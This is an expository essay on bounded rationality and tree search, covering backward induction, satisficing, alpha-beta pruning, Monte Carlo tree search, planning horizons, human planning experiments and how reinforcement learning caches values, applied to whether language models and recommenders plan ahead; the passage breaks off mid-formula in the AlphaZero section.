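# Do language models and recommenders plan over a tree of possible outcomes? Bounded rationality and heuristic choice in learned agents

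## Decision trees, and why no agent searches a large one in full

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem in which one choice leads on to others. It branches forward from the present. Each branch stands for something the agent could do or something that could happen, and each complete path ends in an outcome. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, often pictures a rational agent as one that draws the whole diagram and takes the best branch. (Machine learning uses the same name for a classifier that sorts cases by a series of tests, which is a different thing.)

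A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and a recommender picks the videos, posts or products that a user sees next. Both make long runs of choices, and each choice changes what can come after it, so an observer can draw a tree of the possible choices for either system. This does not mean that the system itself uses a tree. An example small enough to solve by hand helps show what using one would involve.

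### The parts of a tree, and how to solve one

A decision tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks the branch, and chance nodes, where something outside the agent's control determines it and each branch has a probability. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might reach. The horizon is how far ahead outcomes count in the choice, measured in steps or time.

Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, and then choose once more.

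| First choice | Pays now | Second choice pays | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 or 2 | 6 or 7 |
| B | 2 | 0 or 9 | 2 or 11 |

A myopic chooser looks only at the immediate payment, so it takes A, which pays 5, over B, which pays 2. Backward induction starts with the second choice. The best second payment is 2 after A and 9 after B, so the most an agent can collect in total is 7 through A and 11 through B. An agent that reasons this way takes B, giving up 3 now to gain 7 later.

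The value of a chance node is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If luck decided the second step after B, with probability p of getting the 9 and otherwise nothing, B would be worth 2 + 9p, which is more than A's 7 only when p is above 5/9. If a coin flip decided the second step on both branches, each option would be worth 6.5. The value of the first choice therefore depends on how well the agent will choose later, so seeing an agent take A is not enough to conclude that it is myopic.

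The same procedure works on any finite tree. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) defines the value of a tree as the expected value of deciding optimally at every choice node, and computes it backward from the ends. Each outcome has its own value. The value of a chance node is the probability-weighted average of the values of the nodes directly after it, and the value of a choice node is the highest value among the nodes directly after it.

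Backward induction already saves a lot of computation, because it finds the best policy without comparing them all. The A/B tree has three choice nodes with two options each, so there are eight complete policies. A tree with ten successive two-way choices has 1,024 paths and 1,023 choice nodes, so there are 2 to the power 1,023 policies, or about 10 to the 308. Backward induction needs to visit each node only once to find the best of these, but it can't skip any nodes, which is a problem in a large tree.

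### How fast the tree grows

A tree with b options at each of d steps has b to the power d complete paths. If chance can make each choice turn out in k ways, the count rises to (b × k) to the power d.

Chess is the classic case. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, observed that perfect play is possible in principle. The rules force every game to end, so a machine could list all continuations and work backward from the wins, draws and losses. Two players with unlimited intellect, Shannon joked, would sit down, look at the pieces, and at once resign or agree a draw. Then came the arithmetic. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10 to the 120. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon wrote, the first move would take over 10 to the 90 years. (That is far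 too kind. His own figures give about 10 to the 106.)

Recommenders and language models have far more options at each step than a chess player does, so their trees grow faster. A recommender that fills ten places from a catalogue of 100 million items has 10^80 possible sequences. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can write a 100-token passage, about one short paragraph, in 10^500 ways. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 passages, not counting the replies a reader might give.

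Faster hardware helps very little against this kind of growth. A machine a million times faster could search about four moves deeper into a chess game, two for each side, and roughly one token deeper into the full tree of tokens.

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and merging them reduces the search. Shannon considered a "dictionary" that lists every chess position with its correct move. He put the number of positions at about 10 to the 43, which is far below 10 to the 120 but still too many to list. Such dictionaries now exist for positions with few pieces. Hammond cites the Lomonosov tablebases, which give perfect play for every legal position with at most seven pieces.

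But a problem with a huge tree can be easy. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and Shannon describes a rule that makes searching unnecessary. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against good play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so whoever moves next is losing. A machine only has to find a move that leaves its opponent in such a position, and Shannon reported that a Nim-playing machine already existed and played perfectly.

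Even a small tree can be hard to search. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Yi Liu (2026) studied a single choice with no later steps. The agent knows how a signal is generated, as a user might learn from a platform's disclosure how its algorithm turns profile data into a recommendation. It sees one signal and must pick the action with the highest expected value. Liu proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do this correctly for every signal-generating process unless one action is best whatever the truth is. The result holds even with only two possible signals. In the proof, the signal's implications depend on whether more than half of the inputs to a logical formula make it true. The answer determines which of two actions the agent's beliefs favor.

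Settling for a nearly best action does not help if the guarantee must hold after every signal. Under a similar assumption, the agent can efficiently achieve only the guarantees it could meet by ignoring the signal. Sampling works when the number of possible signals is limited and the agent needs only good average performance with high confidence. These are worst-case theorems, and everyday inferences may well be easier, but they imply that a short tree does not guarantee that exact rational choice is practical.

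### Simon's reply: choose well enough

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), included the limits of real agents in the definition of rational choice. The alternative is to keep the full calculation as an ideal, even if nobody can carry it out, and treat real agents as poor copies of it. Simon argued that limits on computation, though internal to the agent, can restrict a choice in the same way that an animal's top running speed restricts what it can do.

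In Simon's account, the classical theory requires an agent to have a set of alternatives, a set of possible outcomes, a pay-off for each outcome and, under the expected-value rule, a probability for each outcome given each alternative. The agent must also be able to rank all the pay-offs against one another and anticipate every consequence. Simon found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform these computations. He based his own proposals on what he called casual empiricism, meaning ordinary observation of how people decide, and did not claim that people always follow them.

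Simon's central proposal in 1955 was to replace the full scale of pay-offs with a cut-off, the aspiration level. Outcomes at or above it are satisfactory. The agent examines alternatives one after another and takes the first satisfactory one. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search tends to end. In a companion paper of 1956, Simon named this behaviour satisficing. The broader term, bounded rationality, means choosing sensibly under limits on time, information and computation. According to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper, that term first appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

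Simon's example was the sale of a house. Suppose the seller has three days, each day's best offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller will accept any offer on the last day. Backward induction starts with day three, which is worth $15,000 on average. On day two the seller should therefore refuse $12,000, which makes that day worth $16,000. On day one the seller should hold out for $18,000, which makes the whole plan worth about $16,667. A satisficer who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 averages about $16,333, a loss of 2 percent. A satisficer content with $12,000 takes the first offer and averages $15,000. Satisficing requires less information, however. Simon pointed out that to set the best price for each day, the seller needs virtually complete information about the offers still to come, whereas a real seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts.

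Simon's second example was chess, where eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ continuations. He tried a selective procedure on two middle-game positions. The player looks for clearly won positions, picks a move that might lead to one, and checks the opponent's replies. This left fewer than 100 lines to examine in each case. The reduction is striking, but two positions are hardly a test of the procedure.

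Selecting branches this way can also leave out the most important one. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, failed to see that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him in one move. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond interprets the blunder as a failure to revise a simplified model of the game when it no longer fitted the position.

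Hammond also criticizes satisficing itself. If a good-enough option turns up at once, the aspiration level was probably too low, and the obvious reason to stop searching is that more search would take more effort than it was worth. On this view, an agent should satisfice in deciding how detailed to make its model, then choose the best option within that model. In a tree, that means cutting off whole branches and replacing each with an estimate of its value.

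Simon partly foresaw the objection. He accepted that an agent could work out how long to keep searching if it knew how much effort finding further alternatives would take, but he argued that in general it does not know this. The disagreement is about whether the agent can estimate if more thought would be worth the effort, a problem that has its own literature. As descriptions of an existing system, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, since in both the system leaves most of the tree unexamined.

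### Savage's small worlds: the list of outcomes is a simplification too

The tree discussed so far is too large to search in full, but it is complete, because the rules of chess fix every legal move and every way a game can end. Most decisions have no such rules, so somebody has to decide what goes into the tree.

Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gave the standard axioms for maximizing expected value when the probabilities are the agent's own. His theory follows the proverb "Look before you leap", in that the agent decides once, in advance, on a policy that covers every contingency, instead of crossing bridges when it comes to them. Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, quotes his father's admission that planning a picnic or a game of chess this way is "utterly beyond our power". Leonard Savage wrote that people instead artificially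 confine their attention to a "small world" in which looking before leaping is possible. He could give no sharp rule for selecting one, and thought it a matter of judgment and experience.

His picnic example shows how hard the selection is. A person who can afford only one of them must buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket before knowing where the picnic will be. One branch of the tree could end with "owns a racket" as an outcome, but the value of owning a racket depends on what happens next. The branch might continue to an afternoon on a shadeless beach, where the racket is no use and friends are swimming. An outcome in one tree is a node in the middle of a more detailed tree, and the axioms don't specify where to stop.

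An agent cannot search the full tree for either the picnic or the chess game, but the reasons differ. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Ken Binmore (2017) counts a game as a small world almost by definition, because its possibilities are all given. For Binmore, a world is large when the agent cannot examine in advance every situation it might face. In science, people cannot even guess which possibilities will later seem reasonable. More computing power would therefore help with chess, but it would do much less for a possibility that nobody has put in the tree. Binmore recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside small worlds, and complains that many economists now do so as a matter of course.

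Hammond illustrates the danger with Homer's story of the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. In the first sailors' decision tree, they could either pass near the island and get home early or avoid it and get home late. Backward induction on that tree correctly favors the short route, but the tree omitted the possibility that they would stay to listen, and they died. The sorceress Circe enlarged the tree for Odysseus by adding that branch, then the option of stopping the crew's ears with wax, and finally the option of tying Odysseus to the mast so that he could listen and live. Each addition changed the best choice or the best available result.

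Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued more generally that analysts construct small worlds. Analysing a decision in these terms means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the resemblance may be good or poor. Likewise, anyone who draws a tree for a language model's conversation or a recommender's session chooses the branches, and the system may have nothing that corresponds to them.

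### Four questions behind one phrase

When someone remarks that an AI system "has a tree" of possible futures, the remark could answer any of these questions:

1. Can an observer describe the situation as a tree?
2. Did training reward the system for later outcomes, or only for immediate ones?
3. Does the system compute over future branches at the moment it chooses?
4. If the system writes down possible branches, does the writing affect its choice?

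A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a small program can learn the A/B problem by trial and error. It plays thousands of rounds, receives only the total at the end of each, and gradually favours the actions that came before high totals. It ends up storing three entries: "start with B", "take the 2 after A" and "take the 9 after B". Its programmer then adds a routine that prints "A leads to 7 at best, B to 11" after every first choice.

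An observer can draw the tree, which is the table near the start of this section. Training did reward later outcomes, since the reward was the total. When the program chooses, however, it looks up one entry and computes nothing about what comes after. The comparison it prints is accurate but has no effect on the choice, because the printing routine runs afterward. The program still collects 11 every time, as backward induction would. An observer has to change the problem to distinguish the program from an agent that works backward. If the 9 became a 0 and the new payments were visible, an agent that worked backward would switch to A and get 7, while the program would keep choosing B and get 2 until it had more training.

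The seven-piece chess tables work in much the same way, giving perfect play from stored results with no look-ahead during the game. A program can also look ahead without any training, as in the chess program Shannon outlined, which would compare future positions before every move.

The first question is the easiest to answer yes to, because a patient observer can draw a tree for almost anything that acts more than once. The other three require evidence about the system itself. What training rewarded depends on the training objective and the data. Whether the system computes over future branches depends on its internal activity while it chooses. The role of written branches can be tested only by altering or removing the writing and seeing whether the choice changes. "Has a tree" is ambiguous until a speaker specifies which of the four questions they mean, so two people can agree on every fact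 about the system and still disagree about whether it has one.

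## How to choose well without searching the whole tree

An agent that cannot search its whole tree can stop early and estimate the rest, skip branches that cannot affect the choice, sample a few continuations, or follow a rule that needs no tree. If it does search, it also has to decide when more searching is no longer worth the extra computation.

### Stopping early and estimating the rest

Depth-limited search builds the tree only to a fixed number of steps. An evaluation function, which is a quick heuristic formula, estimates the value of each position at the cut-off, and backward induction then uses these estimates as if they were final outcomes. The best-known evaluation function in chess gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead (two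 for each side) means evaluating 30^4, or 810,000, positions, which a computer can do easily.

An evaluation function's estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they put the options in the right order. In the A/B problem from the previous section, A pays 5 now and at best 2 later, while B pays 2 now and at best 9 later. Suppose an agent looks one step ahead and guesses that the rest is worth 2 after A and 6 after B. It compares totals of 7 and 8 and correctly chooses B, even though it guessed 6 instead of 9. Any guess above 5 for B would have led to the same choice. Errors in the estimates matter most when the options are close in value.

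The typical failure comes from something just past the cut-off. If a chess program stops searching right after its queen captures a pawn, it counts a pawn gained, even if the opponent's next move takes the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Shannon warned that piece counts make sense only in quiet positions, and chess programs usually search past the limit until the captures are over. They still miss slower dangers, such as a pawn that will become a queen in ten moves, unless the evaluation function has a term for them.

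### Alpha-beta pruning: skipping what cannot matter

Alpha-beta pruning skips branches without changing the answer. It works in games where one player wants a high value and the other a low one. Here is a case with three moves and three possible replies to each.

| Move | Value after each reply | Value if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| Y | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| Z | 7, 4, 6 | 4 |

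A program that starts with X finds that X guarantees 3. The first reply to Y gives 2, so the opponent can hold Y to 2 or less. Y is therefore worse than X, and the program skips the other two replies, including the one worth 9. It then examines all three replies to Z, finds that Z guarantees 4, and plays it. In total, it examines seven of the nine positions.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. Starting with Z, it would have dropped X after seeing the 3 and Y after seeing the 2, for five positions in total. In the order Y, X, Z, it would have looked at all nine. The "alpha" in the name is the value the player to move can already guarantee, and "beta" is the same for the opponent. Keeping track of both allows similar cuts deeper in the tree.

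With perfect move ordering, a four-move search in chess examines 1,799 positions instead of 810,000, so the same effort allows a search nearly twice as deep. If the perfect order were known in advance, there would be no need to search, so programs use a heuristic to choose which moves to try first. A poor choice slows the search but never changes the result. A full search to the same depth would give the same answer, including any mistakes caused by the evaluation function.

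The method requires an opponent, or at least known limits on the payoffs. When an agent makes all the later choices itself, one bad continuation doesn't limit how good a branch can be, because the agent could choose a different continuation.

### Monte Carlo tree search: sampling the promising parts

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree unevenly, going deeper where the results so far look good. It repeats a round of four steps:

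1. Selection: start from the present position and follow moves through the tree built so far, taking the move with the highest score at each position, until the tree runs out.
2. Expansion: add a new position there.
3. Evaluation: estimate its value, either by playing the game to its end with random moves or by applying an evaluation function.
4. Backup: add the result to the running average of every move on the path.

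When time runs out, the program usually plays the move that it has tried most often. The score in the selection step is

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well and the second favors moves with few trials. Suppose that after 100 visits one move has 80 trials and an average of 0.6, and another has 20 trials and an average of 0.5. With c = 1 the scores are about 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the weaker-looking move next. With c = 0.2 they are about 0.65 and 0.60, and it stays with the favorite.

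Sampling can miss a trap. If a move allows the opponent 30 replies, of which one wins by force and the other 29 lose, random play will at first make the move look about 97 percent safe. A sampling search finds the winning reply only after it has visited the move enough times, whereas a search of every reply would include it from the start.

The selection formula used in the UCT algorithm comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) argues that this is the wrong theory. A gambler pays for every pull of a bad machine, but simulating a terrible move takes a program no more computation than simulating a good one. The formula therefore steers the search away from low-rated moves too strongly, and it has no rule for when to stop searching and move. The paper's alternatives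 did better than the bandit rule on one-shot choices and in Go.

### Rules that ignore the tree

Some rules pick an option without considering the future. Doctors can use a well-known example, from the physicians Lee Green and David Mehr, to decide whether a patient with a possible heart attack should go to the coronary care unit. If the electrocardiogram shows a certain change in the "ST segment", the patient goes there at once. Otherwise, the patient goes to a regular bed unless the main complaint is chest pain. If it is, the patient goes to coronary care only if at least one of five other risk factors is present.

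Psychologists call this a fast-and-frugal tree. It sorts patients using questions about their present state, rather than branching over possible outcomes. The doctor doesn't need probabilities or an estimate of what will happen in either bed.

Take-the-best is a similar rule for choosing between two options. The chooser checks clues from the most to the least reliable and picks an option using only the first clue that distinguishes them. An even simpler rule, 1/N, divides money equally among N investments. When the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 1/N with models that optimize a portfolio from past returns, none consistently beat it.

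Such rules can reflect later consequences without computing them, if their designers considered those consequences. The doctor's rule exists because of what happens to untreated heart patients. But like the lookup program in the previous section, it would not adjust if those consequences changed.

### When to stop thinking

An agent that searches has to decide whether to search further. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a search as an action that takes time and may improve the agent's choice. The value of a step is the expected value of the agent's best option after it, minus the value of the best option now, minus the value lost to the time the step takes.

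In the earlier A/B problem, the agent knows that A is worth 7 in total but has not worked out what follows B. It thinks the second payment is equally likely to be 9 or 0, so B is worth either 11 or 2, an average of 6.5. Without further thought it would take A and get 7. If one computation would reveal B's value, the agent would switch to B for 11 half the time and stay with A for 7 the other half, averaging 9, an improvement of 2. If the computation costs 0.5, its net value is 1.5 and the agent should do it. If it costs 3, the agent should take A without doing the computation.

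If the second payment could only be 4 or 0, B would be worth 6 or 2. The agent would be just as unsure of B's value, but A would be better either way. The computation would not help, because a computation improves a decision only when its result might change the choice.

Russell and Wefald estimated the value of each step as if it were the last. An Othello program that chose its steps this way soundly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. They also showed that the assumption does not hold in general. Suppose B's total is the sum of two hidden parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4, and uncovering a part subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. Uncovering one part can raise B's expected value to 6 at most, which is still less than A's 7, so an agent that treats the step as its last chooses A without uncovering anything. A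 more patient agent uncovers the first part and, if it is a 4, the second. One time in four, it finds that B is worth 8 and gains 1 by choosing B over A. On average, this adds 0.25 to its score, while uncovering the parts subtracts 0.15.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step estimate favors more computation, so does the best possible policy. An agent that follows the estimate therefore never computes for too long, but it often stops too early. They also proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation, which is 2 / 0.5, or four, in the first example above.

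Much longer runs are possible even when the average is four. Hay and colleagues describe an agent with one option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts a small fixed amount from its reward. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the agent knows as much about the second option as it did at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, however many simulations the agent has already run. Long runs are very unlikely, but no fixed number of simulations is always enough, so even an ideal agent can lose more reward to simulation than the decision was worth.

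All this assumes that the agent can estimate what a computation is likely to find. Simon doubted that it generally could, and the estimate itself takes computation. The statistician I. J. Good called it "Type II rationality" when an agent decides perfectly what to think about before it acts, but that decision is often harder than the original problem.

Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way around this in the 1990s. They asked which program is best, rather than whether each thought is optimal. A program is boundedly optimal if it achieves the highest expected utility, in a given range of environments, of all the programs that a given machine can run. Time spent deciding what to think about counts against it like any other time. By this standard, a program with no look-ahead can be ideal. The lookup program that stored "start with B" would be hard to improve on as long as the payments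 stayed the same.

### Two ways to judge a shortcut

Psychologists use a similar idea, *resource-rational analysis*, to explain human behavior. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes it as a way to derive models of people's strategies from the assumption that they make rational use of limited cognitive resources. A researcher specifies the task, the available mental operations and the mental resources each one uses, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do.

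Researchers who study ecological rationality, a program associated mainly with psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, judge a rule by how well it performs in a particular environment. Take-the-best should do well, for instance, when information is scarce or when the most reliable clue outweighs all the others combined. It has sometimes predicted new cases more accurately than regression models that use every clue.

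When data are scarce, a rule that ignores most clues can predict better than a model that gives each clue its own weight. The model has to estimate those weights from past cases, and with few cases they will partly fit chance patterns. The simpler rule makes a systematic error, which statisticians call bias, but its results vary less from one sample to the next, and this reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

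Supporters of ecological rationality object to treating heuristics as inferior approximations of an optimal calculation. Outside what Savage called small worlds, people usually don't know the options and probabilities that optimizing requires. If the probabilities are badly wrong, the "optimal" answer may be worse than the one a simple rule gives.

Resource-rational theorists reply that a collection of heuristics explains too little. It depends on researchers thinking of the right ones, and it doesn't predict which one people will use in a new situation or explain why. An optimal strategy that explicitly accounts for the time and computation it uses avoids all three problems. They can also argue that a statistician who properly accounted for uncertainty in the estimates would often ignore weak clues too, so take-the-best may itself be close to optimal given the data.

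The reply is good, but the statistician needs to know roughly what kind of environment produced the data, and the other side says that knowledge is missing. The two sides agree more than they seem to, since both expect a good rule for one environment to fail in another. They disagree about whether anyone can describe an environment well enough to calculate the best rule for it, and the answer surely varies from case to case.

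### Why a shorter horizon can be better

The usual reason for planning only a few steps ahead is to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a shorter horizon can also lead to better choices, even with unlimited computation, when an agent has learned its model of the world from limited data.

The A/B problem can illustrate this too. Suppose that after B the agent gets 9 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B is then worth 5.6 on average, less than A's 7. The agent does not know the probability and has seen only one earlier try. If that try happened to pay 9, as it will 40 percent of the time, an agent that believes its data will value B at 11 and choose it. A myopic agent takes A, which is right. With ten branches like B and one earlier try of each, the chance that at least one of them paid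 9 is over 99 percent, so the far-sighted agent will nearly always go wrong. (If the true probability were 0.9, the myopic agent would be the one making the mistake.)

Jiang and colleagues generalized the argument. They measured the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 to about 100. The problem sets the discount factor used to evaluate results, written γ_true in the formula below, but an agent can plan with a smaller one.

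They then counted the policies that could be optimal under some pattern of transitions between states, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it includes a large share of all possible policies. A longer horizon therefore gives the agent more policies to choose from and more chances to overfit, which here means choosing a bad policy that looks best by accident.

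The resulting bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model is

(γ_true − γ) / ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ)) × R + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAP / δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_true. The second is the loss from relying on an estimated model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best horizon tends to be intermediate and to lengthen as data accumulate.

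The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For γ_true = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, its first term alone is 90R, while the most an agent could collect is 100R. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of experience. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.7, which corresponds to a horizon of about three steps instead of 100.

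A similar pattern appeared when the simulator was perfect and only the number of simulations was limited. On a benchmark where a robot searches for valuable rocks, UCT scored highest at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Looking further ahead spreads the same number of simulations over more possible futures, so the estimates become less reliable.

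With an accurate model and enough computation, planning less far ahead can only lose value. Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied which features of the rewards and transitions keep that loss small in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. An agent can also vary its horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much the model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. This made learning significantly more efficient in the paper's tests.

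### How far ahead people look

People face the same problem, and psychologists can measure how they handle it, for example by having them search on a screen instead of in their heads. In a task called Mouselab-MDP, a participant guides a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web. Each spot on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a spot reveals its value but takes three seconds, and the participant can stop clicking and move at any time. The clicks show which possible outcomes the person inspects, and in what order.

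In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. About 82 percent of their clicks continued a route that looked best so far, compared with 52 percent for random clicking. They were more likely to stop when the best route had a high value, and especially when it was well ahead of the next best.

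Later experiments varied where the large gains and losses lay along each route. People compared first steps when the large amounts were there, and followed one route to its end before trying another when they were at the end. When people could click anywhere, they tended to start with the final points if most of the gains and losses were there. But they also had a habit of working forward from the start, even when this brought no advantage.

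The resource-rational model predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of standard heuristics in seven of the eight environments tested, which is some evidence for the resource-rational school. (A version that valued each click as if it were the last did poorly, for the reason Hay and colleagues give.) But the participants knew the odds, practiced with immediate feedback and could see everything they had uncovered. That is a small world, where supporters of ecological rationality would expect optimization to work best.

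When researchers can't record clicks, they have to infer the search from the choices. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Its model of a player combines several of the methods above. The model scores positions by counting features such as three in a row, extends the line of play that looks best, and drops branches with low scores. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do. When fitted to each of 40 players, it predicted about 41 percent of their moves in games not used for fitting, far above chance. Versions without the tree search did worse. The positions the model examined also partly matched where players looked on the board.

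Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their planning depth, the length of the main line of play in the fitted model, increased by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The quality of the players' evaluations did not improve, but among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth increased with practice and evaluations improved too.

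When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned deeper but did not play detectably better, apparently because they also overlooked more. Experts may search deeper partly because of pattern recognition. They were better at reconstructing the features of a board from memory, which suggests that they evaluate each position faster and so can consider more positions.

The estimated depths, mostly between 4 and 6 moves, warrant some caution because they are higher than players themselves reported and higher than earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Depth still increases with practice in that version, so the increase is better supported than the specific depths.

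Beginners seem to do much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 board games by varying the rules of tic-tac-toe and similar games. Their model of a beginner looks only one move ahead and, with some randomness, chooses moves that advance its own line or block the opponent's. To judge a whole game, it simulates about six matches between two such players and uses the results.

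Before playing, 238 people estimated how likely each side was to win. The one-move model explained 81 percent of the variation in their average answers, about as much as the noise in the answers allows. A model that searched about five moves deep explained 65 percent, Monte Carlo tree search 60 percent and random play 47 percent. Another 302 people played the games, each game only once. The one-move model best described their moves in 37 of 41 games. It did worse in some games with unusual rules, such as those where completing a line loses. Late in a game, deeper models fitted about equally well.

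The one-move result is compatible with the depths of 4 to 6 in four-in-a-row. The players there had many games to practice on, and the two models evaluate positions differently, so their depths are not on the same scale. "Flat" here means that each imagined player looks only one move ahead, but the imagined game usually runs to its end. The beginner in this model therefore considers distant outcomes without comparing the alternatives along the way. The model evaluates about 500 times fewer positions than the five-move version. For the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could calculate the correct result, people's estimates tracked it fairly well.

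## How training builds shortcuts into a learned system

The players in those experiments worked out their moves during the game, but a learned system can do much of that work in training. Each time it acts, the training procedure uses the consequences to adjust the numbers that determine its later choices. Once trained, the system may need only those numbers to choose.

### Learning a value instead of working it out

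The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses a single step of backward induction:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. If the outcome is uncertain, the right-hand side is an average over the possible outcomes. With γ = 1, the values in the A/B problem are 5 + 2 = 7 for A and 2 + 9 = 11 for B.

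To solve the equation by backward induction, an agent must know the payments in advance. Temporal-difference learning lets it start from guesses instead. After each step, the agent moves its old guess part of the way toward a better-informed one:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the guess. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, all values start at 0, and in every round the agent takes B, for a reward of 2, and then a second action, for a reward of 9. In the first round, the second action's value is still 0 when B is updated, so B's value becomes 0 + 0.5 × (2 + 0 − 0) = 1. The second action's value then becomes 4.5. In the second round, B's value becomes 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 4.5 − 1) = 3.75, which includes part of the later reward. With further rounds, B's value approaches 11.

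The same calculation for A, followed each time by the 2, gives this comparison:

| Rounds of each option | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5.38 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 6.97 | 10.90 |

The agent would still choose like a myopic one after two rounds of each option, but would choose B after three. An agent that always took the option with the higher number might never try B a third time, so a learner has to sometimes try the option that looks worse.

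The trained agent compares two cached values, about 7 and 11, and takes the larger. The 9 shaped one of them during training, but like the lookup program described earlier, the agent computes nothing about the second step when it makes its first choice. If the 9 became a 0, the agent would take B three more times before B's value fell below 7, even with learning switched on.

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count in the stored numbers. A is worth 5 + 2γ and B is worth 2 + 9γ, so B is higher only when γ is above 3/7. An agent trained with γ = 0.3 would choose A, at 5.6 against 4.7. It would behave myopically and an agent trained with γ = 1 would not, but both choose by comparing two stored numbers.

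Chess has too many positions to list their values in a table, so in problems this large a neural network estimates the values and can do so even for situations that were not in its training data. Policy gradient methods can work without values, by making an action more likely when a high total reward followed it. Developers can use either approach to train a recommender on what users do later.

### Compressing a search into a network

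A network can also learn from the results of a search, as in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned from its own searches. Given a position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to try and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches. Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search visited each move.

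Suppose the network gives moves X, Y and Z probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A search of 400 simulations visits them 100, 280 and 20 times, because Y turned out better than it looked. Training then pushes the network's probabilities toward 25, 70 and 5 percent by reducing the loss

−Σ π(a) × log p(a)

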